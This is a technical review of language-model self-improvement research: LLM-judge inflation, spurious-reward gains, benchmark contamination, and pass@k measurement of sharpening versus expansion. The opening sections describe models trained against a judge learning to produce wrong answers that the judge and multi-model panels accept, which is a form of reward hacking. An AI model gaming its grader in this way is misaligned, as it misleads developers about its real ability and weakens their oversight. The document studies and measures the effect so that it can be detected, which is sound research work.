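Training a model against a somewhat informative judge can make the judge uninformative. As the first section reported, this happened in Zhou's loop when the model could not write out its reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20 when measured against the GSM8K answer key, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

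The judge's pass rate depends on the model's accuracy *A*, the share *t* of right answers that the judge accepts, and the share *f* of wrong answers that it accepts:

pass rate = *A*·*t* + (1 − *A*)·*f*

At the start, *A* was 0.21, *t* 0.96 and *f* 0.65, which gives 0.72. In the run with the least inflation, *f* rose to 0.91 while *A* and *t* hardly changed. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones (89% against 65%, on a smaller sample), so the rise in *f* did not happen simply because the judge became more lenient.

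The filter also became less useful during training. At first, about 28% of the answers the judge accepted were right, seven points above the model's overall accuracy. After training, about 21% were right, one point above overall accuracy, which had not improved.

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *A*. Zhou's loop came close to this limit, with an excess of 73.5 points out of a possible 79. When the model could reason, its accuracy on a related test was 84%, so the excess could be at most 16 points, and it was about 9. The pass rate can therefore overstate accuracy most in loops that use problems near the edge of a model's ability.

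Zhou also ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The judge's excess then barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the inflation came from the judge, not the training method. The inflation does not happen every time, since the pass rate rose clearly in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge.

Adding judges helped less than one might expect. A panel of three models from different families, which had to agree to accept an answer, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When the model was trained against the panel itself, that share rose from 41% to 73%. In *Mind the Gap*, by contrast, combining two ways of judging widened the gap for one small model from 5.3 to 7.7 points, but no model had yet been trained against that combination.

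When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. This depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. Zhou's judge, which could reason, solved 93% of them, while the model it was judging could not reason and solved about 20%. On programming tasks, the same rule made a weaker judge slightly worse. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Using this as the training reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy stayed flat.

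### When the final grader shares the bias

Chen and colleagues derive how far off a measured gain is when the final grader shares the bias of the judge in the loop. Let *u* be a system's true score and *b* the judge's bias, the amount by which it systematically overrates that system. The final grader shares a fraction *λ* of this bias, so its score is

*a* = *u* + *λ*·*b* + noise

where the noise averages to zero for every system the loop could select. Subtracting the starting system's score from the final system's and averaging gives

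measured gain = true gain + *λ* · (growth in *b*)

A constant bias cancels out, so only growth in the bias distorts the result. The audit is right on average if *λ* is 0, but it reproduces the full illusory improvement if *λ* is 1.

Zhou had other models mark the same answers, so *λ* can be estimated for each of them. In the run with the least inflation, the loop's own judge overrated the starting model by 51 points and the trained model by 72, so its bias *b* grew by about 21 points. Another grader's *λ* is the growth in that grader's bias divided by this figure. The pass rates below are calculated from Zhou's acceptance rates and the model's accuracy.

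| Grader | Passed before training | Passed after | Estimated *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the loop's own judge | 72% | 92% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 93% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 58% | 0.3 |
| Answer key | 21% | 20% | 0 |

An auditor who used Gemma, a model from a different family, as the final grader would have reported a gain of 12 points, although the true change was slightly negative. Even with Llama as the grader, the reported gain would have been about five points. These values of *λ* are rough, since they come from one run and two stages of training, and they apply only to this task and these instructions. Chen and colleagues note that the same model can share more or less of a bias under a different prompt.

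Estimating *λ* requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Such a reference is often available for mathematics and programming but often unavailable for open-ended writing.

Robotics and driving research has the same problem. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) surveys 56 self-improvement loops in these fields and records whether each paper measures the system exploiting its judge. Several of the robotics papers measured only how often the judge was wrong. A judge's error rate before training is a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards, as Zhou's results show. In the survey's own experiments on robot manipulation, the judge gap reached 10 percentage points of success rate in 13 of 72 cases.

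Some loops also update the judge, so a rise in scores between rounds may reflect only a change in the grading standard. Chen and colleagues suggest testing each new judge against a fixed outside reference before using it in the loop. This makes the judges comparable, but the answers they grade still need a separate check.

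## Reinforcement learning gains under random or self-made rewards

In 2025, researchers found that some models' benchmark scores rise even when the rewards carry no information about the answers. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from its rewards.

### How rewards become updates

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

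1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which shows how it did compared with its group:

   *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. Training makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

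If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and a clipping rule limits how far they can go. Let *ρ* be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, training maximises the smaller of

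*ρ*·*A* and clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)·*A*

where clip keeps *ρ* between the two limits. With *ε* = 0.2, a token that started at 50% gets no further push upwards above 60%, and no further push downwards below 40%.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test.

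| Reward | Answers that received it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those matching the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| One example | correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | those matching a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | each answer with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | those with a result in a box | 13.8 |

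A model can still learn from wrong labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the labels are close to the correct answer, and because the model has to produce a readable final answer to match one. Gains from random rewards are harder to explain, because a correct answer is penalized as often as it is rewarded.

The effect depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

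The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### The case for leaked problems

This difference between old and new tests suggests contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word. The table gives the results in percent.

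| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on the older problems. A second comparison, between Qwen and Llama, is weaker evidence. Qwen gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems and Llama to only 2.4%, but this Llama model solved just 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings, so its low score is little evidence of whether it had memorized them. The instruction-tuned version of Llama solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones.

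Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, separately for expressions with 5 and 10 steps. Exact answers were often long decimals that the model almost never got fully right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and the true value *b*, it was

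*r* = 1 − 0.5·min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5·min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the true value is 100 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the expressions got longer. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

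Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But RandomCalculation, besides being new, tests precise arithmetic instead of worded problems. Its correct reward also gave partial credit, while its random reward was all or nothing. Training with random rewards might bring out a habit that helps with worded problems but not with long decimals.

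In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it became more confident in the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became less confident in the answers and also worse at predicting the full text. The researchers traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activations from the trained model into the original one. They report that adjusting particular neurons in those layers can strengthen or suppress the effect.

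However, they found these layers by treating a question as leaked whenever the model's answer went from wrong to right during training. That group would also include questions the model solved by adopting a better method.

### Habits and prompts

Shao and colleagues identified one such method, which is writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. The table shows that writing code helped the two Qwen2.5-Math models and hurt others. All figures are percentages on MATH-500, and the last column gives the untrained model's accuracy when its answer had to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

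| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Overall | Made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6%. After 150 steps, the model solved 78 more of the 500 problems. It switched from words to code on 142 problems and solved 98 of them, up from 34, which accounts for 64 of the 78. It did slightly worse on the problems where it used code both before and after training. For Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote poor code, nearly all the improvement came from no longer using code.

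Code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but rewarding incorrect answers still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

The starting score was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official chat template, the standard text added around a user's message, and 72.2% without it. After 300 steps of training with random rewards, Shao and colleagues' model scored 70.8%, so the training helped about as much as removing the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points.

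Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting alone achieves. By that standard, the model trained with the correct reward, which reached 78.5%, gained about six points rather than 29. This comparison is rough because the two teams' test settings may differ.

### How noise could push in one direction

Training could bring out leaked answers and old habits, but neither explains why random rewards would favour them. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping rule. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while it stays within the clipping limits. Outside those limits, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away, so the remaining pushes bring it back.

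A token that starts with a probability of 85% has a lower limit of 68%, but its upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so clipping can only push the probability up. Over many updates, this would strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, such as a memorised answer or the start of a Python program. In the original experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain once the researchers switched clipping off, though scores in some runs without clipping rose by chance.

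Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation, which only compares sizes. Over hundreds of updates, a small bias adds up while random changes tend to cancel.

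Gains also appeared outside the Qwen family. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before the unclipped training became unstable. Leakage may still have contributed, because both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on that test. But the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not gain as much, so contamination alone does not guarantee an effect.

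Chen, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If *c* of *G* answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers, on average,

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

of the reward signal that accurate rewards would have given them. With 16 answers, that is 4 when eight are correct and 0.9 when 15 are. However, this loss equals the entire signal from accurate rewards. The formula can explain why noise disturbs strong models less, but not why they improve.

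They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

### Random rewards on new problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) later compared these explanations on newly generated problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its development and trained each for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, with either correct or random rewards. The table gives average results in percent and percentage points.

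| Version of OLMo 2 | Starting accuracy | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly afterwards, early in mid-training | 13.5 | – | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later training stage that uses more carefully chosen, task-focused data. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. The average gain of 26.8 points came from only four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

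Since the problems were new, memorised answers cannot explain these gains. The researchers also replaced each training question with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve or remember. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

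The 68.5% score comes from the best of 32 runs, selected by test score, so it shows what random training can occasionally achieve rather than a typical result. OLMo's mid-training data may also have included similar word problems, and testing on new questions does not rule this out.

Another experiment tested whether the model's current accuracy was enough to explain the effect. Two versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. Since the training data and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves.

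Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model has but does not use reliably. They concede that the model may simply have learned a better way of producing its answers. Their results show that such gains can occur without leakage, but not how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from leakage.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the debate open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping or chance may change the model while its earlier training determines whether the change brings out a stored answer, a useful habit or the expected format.

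The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 recommends using random or self-made rewards as controls. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward beat the random one by 7.7 points. That difference is a better first estimate of what the model learned from the correct answers than the full 29.1-point gain with the correct reward.

### Training on the test questions without their answers

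Majority-vote rewards look more sensible than random ones, because the answer a model gives most often is more likely to be right than a single sample. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, normally applies them to the test itself:

1. The model answers each test question many times, without access to the answer key.
2. The most common answer becomes the provisional label.
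3. Answers that match the label earn a reward, and the model trains on the results.
4. The updated model votes again, so the labels can change during training.
5. The developer measures accuracy on the same questions, now using the answer key.

No correct answers enter the training, so this is not ordinary leakage. Someone with a fixed set of problems to solve could reasonably use the method, and the final score would accurately measure how well the model did on them.

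Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no other answer more than 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its pass@1 on this question rises from 40% to 100%, although it has found no new answer. If the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the same training lowers its pass@1 from 30% to 0%.

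Across the whole test, such training therefore moves pass@1 towards the untrained model's majority-vote score. That score is the natural comparison, and a later section describes an audit that uses it. If the model has memorised the test, the majority vote can also recover leaked answers, which training then makes the model give more consistently.

The score also does not show how the model would do on other questions, because it has adapted to these ones. A developer could check by training on one set of unlabelled questions and testing on another. Shao and colleagues did this in their majority-vote run, using fixed labels. The model gained 27.1 points on MATH-500, so a large rise did not require training on the test questions. But that model had probably memorised much of MATH-500. When they ran TTRL itself on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models and often brought no gain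 on the others.

### Leaks that post-training revives

In the Qwen studies, researchers had to infer what was in the model's training data. For *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim added the test data themselves. They continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model and included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets within the first 2 billion tokens for only one of them.

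The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens they scored nearly the same as their clean counterparts. Both versions then went through either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on the benchmarks' official training problems, which contained no test items.

After this clean training, the contaminated models were ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by about 4 at most. With fine-tuning, they led only on the leaked tests. With GRPO, they also led on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not leaked, but by less. In mathematics, larger models' gains were more concentrated on the leaked test after fine-tuning, but not after GRPO.

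These differences are small given the size of the tests. If two models each solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the margin is about 11 points. These margins don't include chance variation between training runs. The evidence comes more from the repeated pattern across models than from any single comparison, and it is stronger for the revival of the leak than for the wider benefit of GRPO.

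GSM-Plus is also a lenient test of transfer, because a model that remembers the solution to a GSM8K problem may only need to adjust it for the altered version. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that GRPO also benefited from the quality of the planted solutions and from their format, which matched the evaluation prompt exactly.

Still, a model can learn the final answer from a leaked solution, the method, or both. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the method enough to help on other problems. If so, part of the gain is useful ability learned from the test. As with Olmo 3's gain on MuSR, removing the leaked questions from the score would not remove that part.

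The experiment also shows a problem with before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a clean model rises from 50% to 60% during reinforcement learning, while its contaminated twin rises from 50% to 63%. The leak accounts for 3 of the twin's 13 points, even though it had no visible effect on the starting score and the loop used only clean data. A developer who checked only the loop's training data would credit all 13 points to the loop.

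## Telling new ability from more reliable use of old ability

Even if leaked questions didn't contribute to a gain, it may reflect sharpening (more reliable use of old ability) rather than new ability, since both raise pass@1. To tell them apart, researchers have the starting model and the trained model answer each problem many times.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, then

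pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* answers, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* answers picked at random are all wrong. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimator because it is right on average and less noisy than an estimate from only *k* answers. Putting *c*/*n* into the first formula gives a result that is too low on average. With 2 correct answers out of 256, the estimator gives a pass@128 of 75%, while the first formula gives 63%.

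Suppose a test has four problems, and a model answers each one 256 times before training and 256 times after it.

| Problem | Correct before | Correct after | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 224 | 25% → 87.5% | 100% → 100% |
| B | 32 | 160 | 12.5% → 62.5% | 100% → 100% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.8% → 0.8% | 75% → 75% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Average | | | 9.6% → 37.7% | 69% → 69% |

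The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but no better for someone who can check 128 answers. The unchanged pass@128 score is also fragile. If the trained model had missed problem C every time, pass@128 would have fallen to 50%, and if it had solved problem D twice, pass@128 would have risen to 88%. Either change would involve only two of the 1,024 answers, but it could look like a large loss or gain in ability.

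### Sharpening and expansion

A self-judging loop, as described earlier, helps only if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of improvement sharpening, which they define as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly itself:

trained model's answer to *x* ≈ the answer *y* with the highest *r*(*y* | *x*)

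The self-reward *r* can be the model's confidence or its verdict as a judge. In the theoretical analysis, *r* is the log probability that the starting model assigns to the whole answer.

Suppose a model starts with the word "Let" 60% of the time and then gives one of three answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "First" and always gives a fourth answer. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to one of the 20% answers, even though the fourth answer is twice as likely. Finding the most likely whole answer can take a very long search, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Sharpening trains the model to give the most likely answer without that search.

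One self-training method is to sample many answers from a model, keep the one the model itself rates highest, and fine-tune the model on it. This works only if the starting model produces highly rated answers often enough for them to appear in the sample. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement. Both methods train the model toward answers that the starting model rates highly.

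"Sharpening", in the broader sense from the first section, also covers training with an answer key. Expansion means solving problems that the starting model did not solve within a stated number of samples. The number of samples matters because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). A model that fails a problem in all 128 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

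### Do base models reach further?

Yue and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, and made similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model gave tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 answers per problem.

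They also followed one training run on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on 821 others. The table gives results in percent.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 training steps, when the range of problems the model could solve hardly changed. After that, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

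The paper's own figures don't fully support its claim that base models do better on every benchmark. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms it compares, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these test problems. All six exceeded it on MATH-500, by at most 1.2 points. The range of problems the model can solve seems more likely to have stayed the same than to have shrunk.

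With hundreds of tries, a model may also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME 2024. Recall is harder to rule out, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised some AIME 2024 problems (see the previous section), and recalling an answer once in 1,000 tries counts as solving the problem. But leaks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it also appeared with Llama and in programming.

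### Longer training

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and took steps to keep its answers varied. They argue that such training can substantially expand a model's reasoning, especially in areas the starting model had not learned well.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, whose team includes four of ProRL's authors, retested its models on 3,404 questions. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. For the second ProRL model, they found:

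| Who solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

If the two models were equally able, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. The imbalance therefore suggests a real net loss of reach. Some of the 48 gains may still be due to chance, and the imbalance does not show how many.

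Results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% on the first try and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both solved them all. On puzzles that ask for the number of legs in a group of animals, the trained model solved 28% on the first try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries shown, which is better evidence that training added new ability.

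A fall in the total number of problems a model can solve given many attempts can also hide new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that training usually draws only about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot add to the problems the model can solve, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

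The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

The researchers then trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only make wrong answers less likely. A model trained with GRPO as described in the previous section would have learned nothing from such problems. The experiment suggests that the usual choice of training problems causes much of the narrowing.

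Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is evidence that training can add solutions, but not that the model could have found them without that help.

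Other 2026 results favour sharpening to varying degrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* found that the base model overtook the trained one at large *k* in four separate training runs on a programming task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

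### A test made of unsolved problems

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark on which any correct answer counts as expansion. They started with 53,682 problems from two public training collections, filtered them, and checked the answers with stronger models. They then sampled 1,024 answers per remaining problem from each of 21 small models and kept the 181 problems that at least one model never solved. Each model is tested only on the problems it never solved, and its expansion rate is the share of these that it solves at least once in 1,024 tries after training.

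| Starting model | Training | Unsolved problems | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 115 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | reinforcement learning (ProRL, version 1) | 115 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | reinforcement learning (ProRL, version 2) | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 99 | 21.2% |
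| Qwen3-4B-Base | distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The distilled models had different starting points and training, so the comparison is loose, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge. But it does show that models of this size can learn to solve many such problems. The low rates for reinforcement learning are more notable because one of the two collections supplied DeepScaleR's training problems, so that model may have trained on some of its test problems.

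The lower rates may still be partly due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Given another 1,024 tries, the same untrained model has a 40% chance of solving it at least once.

### An untrained model that seemed to expand

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect using a frozen control, an untrained copy of the model that goes through the same evaluation as the trained versions. Any gain or loss the control shows is an artefact.

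The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, using 256 new mathematics problems in each. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The main test was the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, and the model answered each one 128 times at every stage.

The trained versions differed mainly in where their training answers came from. The first trained on the model's own answers that matched the answer key, as in *STaR*. The second trained on the model's own answers that matched the majority vote. The third trained on correct answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. These three used similar numbers of examples. The fourth used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, as in TTRL.

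In one evaluation, the frozen model solved none of 25 AIME problems in 128 tries each. In a second, it solved seven of them, an expansion rate of 28%. A problem counts toward expansion when the model goes from no correct answers to at least one, and a small random change is enough to cause that. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, for example, it has a 53% chance of getting no correct answers in 128 tries and a 47% chance of getting at least one in the next 128.

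By this measure, the version trained with the answer key expanded by 32% and the three majority-vote runs by 17% to 36%. The frozen model's rate ranged from 0% to 36% across its evaluations, with an average of 18%, so the measure could not distinguish self-training from no training. The versions trained on the teacher's answers were above that range, at 55% to 67%.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one removes some false gains but not all of them. The frozen model's seven false gains were all single correct answers, so this rule reduced its rate to zero in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 ordered pairs, and over all pairs the rule still gave an average expansion rate of 5.8%. A version trained by majority vote on the AIME problems themselves had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain next to a control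 of zero. The false rate came close to zero only when the rule required five correct answers, and such a strict rule would miss many real but small gains.

### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

The successful fix was to stop using a threshold. Xu and colleagues combined the 11 evaluations into one baseline of 1,408 answers per problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the trained model's result would be if training had changed nothing.

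Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in its 1,408 tries and the trained model solved it once in 128. If the models are equally good, that one success could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 tries, so the chance that it fell in the last 128 is

128/1,536 = 8.3%

One success is therefore weak evidence. With two successes, the chance that both fell there is

(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) = 0.7%

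Testing 60 problems also makes it more likely that some will appear to improve by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore used a correction that aims to keep false detections to at most 5% of all detections on average. To check the procedure, they left out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as the "after" result. The test detected no improvement in any of the 11 checks.

The table shows how many problems improved in each run, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 tries.

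| Source of training answers | Accuracy (%) | Never solved (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote, run 1 | 18.0 → 21.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Own answers, majority vote, run 2 | 17.8 → 16.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Own answers, majority vote, run 3 | 17.9 → 18.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Own answers, answer key | 17.7 → 19.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Own answers, majority vote as reward | 17.6 → 19.2 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
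| Teacher's answers, run 1 | 18.0 → 31.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher's answers, run 2 | 17.7 → 32.4 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher's answers, run 3 | 17.7 → 33.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| None (frozen control) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, training on the teacher's answers improved results on 8 to 11 per run, while self-training improved results on 0 to 2. This may underestimate the teacher's advantage, because the models trained on the teacher's answers wrote longer answers, and over a third of these hit the length limit and counted as wrong.

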